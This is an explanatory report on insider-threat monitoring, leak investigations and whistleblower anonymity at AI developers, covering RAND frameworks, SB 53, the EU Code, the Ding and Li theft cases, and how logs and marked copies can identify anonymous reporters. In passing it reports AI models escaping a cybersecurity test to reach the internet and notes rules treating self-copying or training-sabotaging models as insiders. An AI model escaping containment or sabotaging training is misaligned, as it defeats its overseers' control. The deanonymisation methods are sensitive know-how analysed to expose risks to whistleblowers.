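# Insider-threat monitoring, leak investigations and whistleblower anonymity at AI labs

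## Why AI developers monitor staff and also promise anonymous reporting

Insider-threat monitoring is the recording and review of what an organisation's own staff do on its systems, to guard against the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what the organisation protects. Companies that develop large AI models particularly need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. These companies also run channels for safety reports, in which staff raise concerns about risks or broken commitments. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest of them to let some of their staff make such reports anonymously.

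Monitoring and anonymous reporting cover the same staff, and often the same laptops. Security teams use access logs, which record which account opened, changed or copied which resource, and when. They also use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing files and messages and flags or blocks some of them, and endpoint telemetry, the activity data that software on staff laptops and phones sends back. An engineer who copies a test result to sell it can leave the same log entries as one who copies it to support a complaint. If confidential information turns up outside the group allowed to have it, the company may open a leak investigation to find out who passed it on. Sometimes that person will have made a protected report, meaning a safety report for which the law forbids retaliation.

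### What an insider could take

Much of the thinking about theft from AI companies goes back to RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out what it would take to keep weights away from different kinds of attacker. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it covers 38 distinct attack vectors and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. The report defines five security levels for defending against them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says roughly that level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for an organisation that a state has made its priority target.

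According to the newsletter RAND Policy Currents, the report also advised companies to immediately cut the number of people authorised to access weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and bring in outside teams to simulate attackers. The first two steps concern the company's own staff. Passwords, firewalls and multi-factor logins don't stop a researcher who is authorised to fine-tune the model, and encrypting the stored files does little against someone whose work requires them decrypted. So the company has to give fewer people access to the weights, limit what any one account can do with them, and monitor what each account does.

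Unlike model weights, training methods don't sit in known places, and RAND took up that problem in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the older framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It kept the 2024 security levels for weights and added a parallel set of five for insights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. The paper's case for protecting methods rests partly on efficiency gains, which a rival who steals the methods gets without doing the research. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

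Insights are hard to protect because they aren't kept in a single file. They can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that cyber controls alone are insufficient. They list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated human-intelligence threats, and weaknesses in the defender's own personnel and processes, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are judgements of feasibility, so they don't show how often insiders steal, but they do explain where labs direct their monitoring. A security team can protect weights by concentrating on a limited number of servers, but to protect methods it has to monitor documents, chat and code repositories, where staff also discuss their worries about safety.

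Insider-threat programmes first appear at level 3 of the 2026 framework, along with formal data classification and segmented networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think level 3 is achievable within recognisable corporate structures, but levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. The higher levels also use compartmentalisation, which means fewer people know everything about any one project. This is sensible security, but it makes an unsigned report easier to trace to its author.

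Insiders can also take unreleased results, such as a new model's scores on a test for dangerous capabilities, which may fit in one sentence. Safety reports are likely to need this kind of evidence, so a company that guards it closely will also be guarding against some staff who want to report a safety concern.

### Why staff may want anonymity from their employer

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

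The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems that outsiders did not, and at the time had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Current and former staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law would not fill this gap, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation.

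The letter's signatories asked companies to accept four principles. The second calls for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Under the fourth, staff would remain free to take their concerns to the public until such a process existed, but the signatories accepted that staff should use it before going public once it did. On this reading, an anonymous channel also helps the security team, because it gives worried employees an alternative to contacting a journalist.

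OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company had opened the line in April 2024, according to its web page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*. But the reply did not address the word "verifiably", which the signatories had not defined. The natural reading is that someone who reports a concern should be able to check for themselves that the company cannot find out who they are.

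A report is *anonymous* if its recipient does not know who made it, and *confidential* if the recipient knows but promises not to tell others. Confidentiality depends on the recipient keeping that promise, while anonymity depends on how much the recipient, or anyone helping them, can work out about the reporter from other evidence.

People usually think about that second risk in terms of the *anonymity set*, meaning everyone who could have made the report, given what an investigator knows. Suppose a company with 3,000 staff receives an unsigned report about one evaluation. If only 40 people could open the results, and none of them talked to colleagues, the set is 40 people. If the access log then shows that six of them opened the file in the week before the report arrived, a random guess among those six has a one-in-six chance of being right, even if the hotline worked perfectly. Compartmentalisation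 increases the reporter's risk, because an investigator who starts with ten people cleared for the project has far less work to do than one who starts with 40.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, drew part of this distinction in a survey question. The question, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), gave companies four possible answers: no anonymous reporting, anonymous reporting with no specified technical measures, anonymous reporting with measures such as an encrypted system, and anonymous reporting with such measures plus confidentiality for people who give their names. A company in the second group may be sincere about protecting anonymity, but its staff have no way to tell what would prevent a report from being traced to them.

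Employees who report concerns only inside their company have less legal protection from retaliation, which gives them more reason to stay anonymous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, notes that under the US Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, don't cover people who report internally but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others, which found that people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure is weaker evidence, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even when internal reporting is no riskier than going to a regulator.

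### The two duties in California and the European Union

The letter soon reached lawmakers. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, quotes the letter's opening paragraphs. Newsom signed the successor bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the act has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

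The European counterpart is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

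The provisions below come from the statute, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, and from the chapter itself, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "Large frontier developers": companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk |
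| Security against insiders | Publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" (Business and Professions Code §22757.12(a)(7)) | Set a security goal that covers insider threats (Measure 6.1); run background checks and insider-threat training (Appendix 4.4); put detection tools on all networks and devices and test personnel integrity (Appendix 4.5) |
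| Reports from staff | Provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosure, with monthly updates to the reporter (Labor Code §1107.1(e)) | Promote a "healthy risk culture"; example indicators include an annual reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation (Measure 8.3) |

California's rules are more specific about anonymous reporting than about security. A company has wide latitude in how it describes its security, and may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Its anonymous channel has to carry messages in both directions, because the company must give the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done.

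SB 53 gives the right to use an anonymous internal channel only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The concern must involve either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code §1102.5. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards critics had sought.

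The narrow definition also weakens anonymity. A company that opened its SB 53 channel only to covered employees would know that anyone who used it belonged to the safety staff. It might even have a list of those employees, because one of the two ways to meet the Act's notice requirement is to send each of them a written notice every year and make sure that all of them acknowledge it. Under AGORA's text of the Act, the company must also share disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Some of those readers will know the safety team well enough to recognise the reporter's phrasing.

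Under the Act, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework or to follow its own. That penalty does not cover the anonymous reporting channel, which falls under the Labor Code and is enforced mainly through lawsuits by employees. Once the evidence in such a lawsuit shows that protected activity contributed to the company's action, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But an employee can hardly sue over retaliation without giving up anonymity to the employer.

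In Europe the imbalance is reversed, and the Code is detailed on security. Signatories undertake to limit how many people have direct access to weights, to set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and to have a security team respond to what the detection tools flag. They may substitute other measures that meet the same objectives. Measure 7.3, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, names RAND's 2024 report as guidance against which a company can describe its security. Under the Code, insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage training, so some of this monitoring targets software as well as staff.

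On whistleblowing, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commits signatories only to promoting a healthy risk culture. It gives the policy reminder and the ban on retaliation as examples of indicators, joined by "and/or", and does not include an anonymous reporting channel among them. Measure 8.3 uses the word "anonymous" only to describe staff surveys. European workers have rights under a separate whistleblower directive, and those rights matter more to someone reporting a concern than anything in the Code.

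Neither SB 53 nor the Code connects its security requirements to its whistleblower provisions. SB 53 does not define "anonymously", and nothing in its whistleblower chapter, or in the Code's Measure 8.3 and security appendix, limits how a security team may use its logs when a safety report comes in. A company could fully meet both sets of duties and still use its logs to identify an anonymous reporter, unless some other law stopped it.

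### What the companies publish about their channels

Among the five large American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. But only OpenAI had published a general whistleblowing policy when AIWI reviewed the field on 27 January 2026. Anthropic had published a partial one, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. Companies without a published policy may still have an internal one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private.

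Anthropic gave the same answer at the time. It has since released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. AIWI found it hard to tell how the reporting policy fits with Anthropic's policies on other kinds of wrongdoing, or how far it covers research partners and the extended workforce. Anthropic also lists three channels for safety concerns on its public transparency page, and it told the Future of Life Institute about technical protections for confidentiality. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) mentions those protections but does not describe them.

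OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is the fullest of the published policies and the only one detailed enough to test against the problem of security logs. It applies to all personnel, including contractors and interns, and treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. Personnel can send safety concerns to the Compliance team directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line that Compliance manages, and Compliance can pass them up as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI judged that the policy met SB 53's core structural requirements but did not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. AIWI also approved of OpenAI letting any employee use the anonymous channel, which keeps the starting anonymity set large.

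Misconduct reports take a different route. Staff may send them to Global Security Investigations, among others, and Security is one of the teams that may lead an inquiry. The policy's examples of misconduct include media leaks, exfiltration of internal information and use of unauthorised communication channels. OpenAI therefore uses the same document to invite staff to report safety concerns anonymously and to ask them to report colleagues who leak. A person who sends a safety concern to Compliance and the same evidence to a journalist could be protected in one process and a suspect in the other. OpenAI promises to share information from reports only with a limited number of people who need to know it. Beyond that, the policy describes no information barrier (rules and controls that stop one part of the company from seeing or using what another part holds).

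OpenAI tells staff that if they report anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Its EU appendix adds that, without the reporter's consent, it will not share information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity, except with authorised personnel or where the law requires it. AIWI pointed out that employees outside the EU cannot tell whether they have the same protection. The first promise applies only to the hotline's metadata, and neither promise covers DLP alerts, laptop telemetry or the company's own logs of who opened files such as evaluation results. OpenAI has also signed a code that calls for detection tools on all its networks and devices.

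## What security monitoring records about an employee

A researcher at a large AI company leaves records in most of the systems she uses on an ordinary day, from the door reader to the printer, and the company can usually match these records to her account.

AI developers publish little about these records. One of the fuller accounts is the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury later convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. It describes Google's monitoring because, under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, lists the company's security practices for the same reason. The law therefore encourages companies to monitor staff and to make the monitoring sound thorough in court.

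### One working day in the logs

The table below lists the records that security monitoring commonly creates during an imaginary researcher's day. Companies differ in which of these records they keep and who may open them.

| What she does | What the company can record | Who can usually read it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badges in at the door | Badge number, door and time, often with camera footage | Physical security staff, investigators | Who is carrying the badge |
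| Signs on | Account, device, IP address (the laptop's network location) and second login step | IT and security teams | Who is at the keyboard after login |
| Opens documents and code | Account, file, time, and whether she viewed, edited or downloaded it | Security team, system administrators, sometimes the file's owner | Why she opened it |
| Sends chat messages and email | Sender, recipients, time and full text | Administrators with search rights, lawyers, investigators | Conversations in person or on personal phones |
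| Browses the web | Sites, times and volume of data | Network and security teams | Encrypted pages, unless the company decrypts its traffic |
| Uploads or emails a file | What the DLP software matched, where the file went, sometimes a copy | DLP analysts | Text she has retyped, converted or encrypted |
| Works on her laptop | Programs run, files copied, USB drives connected; with some products, keystrokes and screenshots | Endpoint security team, sometimes a contractor | A photograph of the screen |
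| Prints a report | Account, file name, page count, printer and time | IT staff, investigators | Where the paper goes |
| Asks the company's AI assistant a question | The prompt, any attached files and the answer | The team that runs the assistant, security team | What she asks an outside model on her own phone |

Most of these records reveal little until someone combines them. Google put badge times and locations, the IP addresses of logins, and two-factor logs into one database, where automated tools and human analysts looked for signs of malicious activity. The system produced an alert if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google also logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China, North Korea or Iran.

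Prompts to an internal AI assistant are the newest of these records and can be the most revealing. The access log might show that the researcher opened an evaluation at two o'clock. If she then pastes part of it into the assistant and asks whether the result is worrying, the prompt log also contains her opinion. Assistants can also make other records less reliable. When an assistant searches for files using her permissions, the access log may show her account opening documents she has never seen.

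Retention periods are harder to establish, and neither the US Department of Justice indictment nor xAI's complaint gives one. Storage costs push companies to delete bulky data, such as screen recordings, sooner than short log entries, and lawyers may order staff to preserve records that could be needed in a dispute. According to the indictment, Google searched Ding's network history in late December 2023 and found uploads from May 2022, so it had kept at least some of those entries for 19 months.

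### How behaviour scoring works, and how often it is wrong

A company with 3,000 staff produces far more records than its security team could read, so many teams use behaviour-analysis software to pick out people whose activity looks unusual.

Monitoring software estimates what is normal for each person. Suppose a researcher opens 40 documents on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If she opens 90 one day, she is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5 standard deviations above her own average. The software can also compare her with her peers in the same way, usually people in the same team or job. It may then add points to her risk score for other events, such as a login at 3 a.m. or a new USB drive, and send her name to an analyst if the total passes a threshold.

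Comparing employees' activity with their own past activity tends to miss slow copying, because taking a few files every week comes to look normal for that person. Comparing them with their peers can catch it, but also keeps flagging anyone with an unusual job, such as a safety researcher who reads evaluation results from many teams.

AI developers don't publish the weights and thresholds they use. Google's alert for mismatched locations is a simple rule that doesn't need a score. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions automated alerts for anomalous and suspicious activity, but not what triggers them.

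Even accurate software will mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose that one of the company's 3,000 employees is a thief, and that the software flags a thief 90% of the time and an innocent person 1% of the time. It will flag about 30 of the 2,999 innocent staff. The expected share of flags that are correct is therefore about

0.9 / (0.9 + 29.99) ≈ 2.9%,

or one in 34. Better detection hardly helps: if the software never missed a thief, the share would only rise to 3.2%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03%, or one innocent person in 3,300.

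These figures are for a single round of scoring. If the company scores everyone monthly and the errors are independent, it will flag about 11% of its innocent staff, or some 340 people, at least once a year. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the same unusual jobs keep producing unusual scores. The software will therefore flag fewer people, some of them repeatedly.

A competent analyst will clear most of the people flagged, but only after looking at what each person did, including the files they opened, where they sent them, and perhaps what they wrote to colleagues. Each round of scoring therefore exposes about 30 innocent people's records to review, even in a month when nobody is stealing. Some of those people may have been gathering evidence for a safety report, which the analyst could discover while ruling out theft.

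### What the companies and the press have disclosed

Some controls protect model weights without recording much about staff. Anthropic's May 2025 report describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights of its more capable models. Anthropic called these limits preliminary. Weights are very large, so a low limit can make copying them slow enough to notice. For example, copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second would take over 11 days. A page of test results could still leave in a fraction of a second under the same limit.

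Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to the model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get approval from a second person. The permission then expires automatically. Unlike an ordinary access log, a system like this can store the employee's stated reason along with the name and time. Anthropic also restricts which programs can run on company devices, uses software that detects attacks on them, and collects security events in a central log for automated analysis.

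Anthropic's standard for these measures covers "basic" insiders, which it defines as people with neither lasting nor temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes anyone who has such access or can request it. That group includes the staff best placed to steal the weights, although they still have to go through two-party control. Anthropic did not claim that the measures would stop its own researchers. In a shorter statement about them, it said its controls were aimed primarily at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

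The evidence on OpenAI's 2025 security controls is press reporting based on unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July Financial Times report of stricter control of sensitive information and more vetting of staff. The changes reportedly sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a rival model in January. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, drawing on the same reporting, describes information compartments so strict that some staff found them almost impossible to work with. OpenAI later refined them. It also required fingerprint scans for some office areas, kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online, and blocked outside connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. These controls mainly restrict access, but they can also produce records because staff have to ask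 for permission to get past them.

The most intrusive recording described in the press reports had purposes other than security. The Daily Beast reported that xAI told staff to install Hubstaff, a time-tracking program. The company's email said the software would give clearer insight into "daily tutoring activities", which suggests it was mainly meant for the workers who help train xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI said it would use Hubstaff only to monitor web addresses and applications during working hours, but staff also had to allow screenshots, and the program tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

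Meta's reported programme goes further because it covers employees' computers across the United States. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (April 2026) described internal memos, seen by Reuters, about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. The tool captures keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, which Meta wants to use to train AI agents to do office work. It also takes occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. RTÉ reported that the tool ran on hundreds of websites, including Slack and GitHub, and that US staff could not opt out. Employees worried that it would capture passwords, immigration status and health information.

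A Meta spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that the company was recording workers because its models needed real examples of how people use computers. According to Allwork.Space, Meta also said that it would not use the data to assess performance. Such promises limit what Meta does with the recordings, but a court order or a change of policy could still give other people access to them.

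Security incidents in 2026 give the labs another reason to tighten their networks. In July, OpenAI disclosed further details of an incident in which AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and accessed Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) says that the incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported. A company might respond by logging more network traffic, including its employees'. But the incident was a failure to contain models, and isn't evidence that OpenAI increased its monitoring of staff.

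### Two thefts that test the case for monitoring

Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice indictment, and continued until 2 May 2023. He took more than 500 files, about ten a week. He copied material from Google's source files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade immediate detection. Data loss prevention software that could recognise the original files might well have missed the PDFs.

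Behaviour scoring might not have helped much either, because heavy use of Notes would not have stood out from Ding's past behaviour. He had kept copious notes in the app since his first day at Google, according to The Wire China.

The files Ding stole described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts them at more than 2,000 pages. None of the trade secrets it describes were model weights, so a limit meant to slow the copying of weights would probably have made little difference. While still at Google, Ding also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

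On about 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a different personal account, and Google's monitoring detected this within a week. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files. Google appears to have accepted his explanation, since the indictment describes no search of his older activity at that point.

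Google discovered the earlier uploads because of information from outside its monitoring system. On about 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched the existing logs of his network activity, and found uploads going back 19 months.

The badge log wrongly placed Ding in his US office on 4, 6 and 8 December, including the day he gave the investigator his explanation. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning his badge on those days while he was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague would have found it harder to sign in as Ding on a fingerprint reader of the kind OpenAI reportedly uses.

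In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. According to The Next Web, the evidence was enough to show what Ding took, but not that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

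On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

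xAI says it discovered its own case much sooner. According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned on 28 July, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and left on 1 August. On 11 August, xAI found the transfer during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent this kind of copying. By then 17 days had passed, and Li had been gone for ten of them.

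Li had deleted his browser history and system logs, and had renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. This didn't hide the transfer, presumably because the security software kept its own records. xAI says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and later agreed to let investigators examine his devices and accounts, but didn't give them the password for the most important account. The company sued him on 28 August.

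xAI later made broader allegations in a separate suit against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm, summarises them: Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, and another engineer copied infrastructure code using AirDrop, which sends files wirelessly between nearby Apple devices. AirDrop transfers don't need to pass through a company's network, so a company that wants to record them has to run software on the laptop itself.

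Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and dismissed an amended version with prejudice in June, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She saw questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring, though xAI had presented them as attempts to obtain secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. These rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct, not xAI's separate claims against Li.

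Logs are much better at showing that a file left than at showing what happened to it afterwards. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that without deep access to a rival's systems, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to the rival's model. xAI's monitoring of its own staff could not provide that access.

These cases support keeping logs more strongly than scoring everyone's behaviour. In both cases, the records helped the company work out what had happened, but only after the files were gone. The cases also don't show how often monitoring works, because thefts that companies never notice don't reach court.

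A company could also use the logs more narrowly, to check people who are leaving. Ding resigned 24 days after his last known upload, and xAI says Li resigned three days after his. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 staff leave in a year and the thief is one of them. If the company ran the same software once on each person leaving, it would flag about three innocent people, and about 23% of its flags would be correct instead of 3%. xAI says it let Li leave without further investigation because he had signed a certificate saying he had returned everything. Checking his recent uploads before his last day might have caught the transfer. But reviewing only people who leave would miss a thief who stays, and Ding would still have had 19 months to upload files.

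## How ordinary security logs can identify an anonymous reporter

Even if a hotline hides its users perfectly, it can fail to protect them, because a useful report contains details that only some of the staff knew. Suppose a researcher anonymously reports that a new model did badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, and that a manager told people in a meeting to leave the result out of a safety review. The company may have no record of who sent the report, but it probably has a record of who opened the test results and a calendar entry for the meeting.

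### Traces of the channel and traces of the content

Sending the report can leave traces in the company's systems. If the researcher opens the reporting page on her work laptop, the network log may record the visit, though usually not what she typed. If the page sits behind the company's sign-on system, that system records her account. Timing alone can identify her when few people use the channel. If a report arrives at 4:12 p.m. and only one laptop connected to the hotline's address in the previous half hour, that laptop's user very likely sent it.

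A two-way channel leaves more traces because the reporter has to come back. Suppose she reads each of SB 53's required monthly updates on her work laptop within two days, and a colleague who has reported nothing has a 10% chance of visiting the page in any such two-day window. If those visits are independent, only about 3,000 × 0.1³ = 3 of her colleagues at a company of 3,000 will have visited in all of the first three windows. In practice there would be more, since compliance staff visit the page for work, but an investigator could exclude them and would not need to read the report at any point.

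She can avoid most of these traces by using her own phone on a mobile network. Traces that link her to the content are harder to avoid, because she left most of them before she thought of reporting anything. She opened the document, accepted the meeting invitation, and perhaps asked a colleague in chat whether the number was right. Small details in her report can further reduce the number of possible sources. If she quotes a sentence that the manager deleted the same afternoon, she probably saw that version, and the access log may show who else did.

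### From 3,000 people to four

An investigator can intersect records, keeping only the people who appear in all of them. For example, if the report cites one document and one meeting, the investigator can look for people who appear in the records of both.

| Evidence | People who fit | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | |
| Opened the document | 240 | 3.6 bits |
| Also attended the meeting | 30 | 3.0 bits |
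| Also visited the reporting page from a company device | 4 | 2.9 bits |

A bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. Cutting the anonymity set from 240 people to 30 provides log₂(240/30) = 3 bits. Identifying one person among 3,000 takes log₂(3,000) ≈ 11.6 bits. After all three filters, four people remain, so the investigator needs only log₂(4) = 2 more bits.

Opening the document puts the researcher in a group of 240, which is little reason to suspect her. Combining that record with others could single her out, and companies have already made records easier to combine in order to catch thieves. A security team that keeps its logs in one database, as Google did with badge times and logins, could use a short query to find who appears in all the relevant records.

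The order of the filters changes how much each one appears to narrow the list, but not who is left at the end. Overlap between the records matters more. If the manager had sent the document to all 30 people at the meeting and they had all opened it, the document's access log would not rule out anyone on the attendance list. Adding up how much each log narrows the list on its own will therefore often overstate how much they narrow it together.

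If the researcher uses her personal phone, she no longer matches the last filter and the set stays at 30. A random guess then has a one-in-30 chance of being right instead of one in four, but an investigator could still interview all 30 people or read all their recent messages.

The set of possible reporters can also be smaller from the start. Suppose the company opens its anonymous channel only to the safety staff whom SB 53 covers, and that they make up 90 of the 3,000. The investigator has gained 5.1 bits before looking at any logs. Some of that gain overlaps with the other evidence, since safety staff are more likely than most to have read the document and attended the meeting. If ten of the 30 people who did both are safety staff, a reporter using her own phone is one of ten candidates. If only one of the four people who visited the page works on safety, that person is the only remaining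 candidate.

### Why the shortlist may contain only innocent people

Each filter is reliable only if the logs are complete. But the reporter may have read the document on a colleague's screen or heard about the meeting over lunch. In either case, an investigator who relies on the logs will rule her out and investigate people who had nothing to do with the report.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the filters wrongly excluded her. The four people on the shortlist then share the remaining 90%, so an investigator who accuses one of them at random has only a 22.5% chance of being right. If each of the three filters independently has a 10% chance of excluding her, the chance that she is not on the shortlist rises to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, and the investigator's chance of being right falls to about 18%.

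The record of visits to the reporting page is probably the least reliable filter, because a careful reporter will avoid company devices. The recorded visitors may have followed a link in an annual policy reminder or been considering a complaint of their own. If the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the author used a personal phone, each of the four visitors is 12.5% likely to be the author and each of the other 26 people about 1.9%. Each visitor would still look more than six times as suspicious as each of the others, despite the 50% chance that none of the four wrote the report.

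But a manager who wants to retaliate doesn't need to know for certain who made the report. The manager could pass over everyone on a shortlist of four for promotion, which would punish at least three people who reported nothing, as well as the reporter if she is on the list.

### Copies with hidden marks

A company that expects a leak can give each recipient a slightly different version of a document. One copy might have "about 40 tests" where another has "roughly 40 tests", and a comma might appear in some copies but not others. Each two-way difference doubles the number of distinguishable copies, so 12 differences give 2¹² = 4,096 versions, enough for all 3,000 staff. If someone attaches the whole document to a report, the investigator can check which variants it contains and look up whose copy it was. The investigator doesn't need to intersect logs to identify the copy, but someone else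 may have taken it from its owner's desk.

A shorter quotation from the document reveals less about who leaked it. A passage containing five of the 12 differences has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, so about 94 of the 3,000 staff would have received the same one. Paraphrasing removes differences in wording, but a company can also vary facts, such as a date or a test score, which remain in a paraphrase. Varying facts in safety documents would be a bad idea, because staff would be making decisions with numbers the company knew were wrong.

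Two colleagues can defeat the simple scheme by comparing their copies. If their patterns were assigned at random, the copies will differ in about six of the 12 places. The colleagues can pick either version at each of those places, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible mixtures, only two of which match their own copies. Since the company has assigned 3,000 of the 4,096 patterns, about 70% of the mixtures will match a third colleague's copy. An investigator who didn't suspect mixing would then accuse that person.

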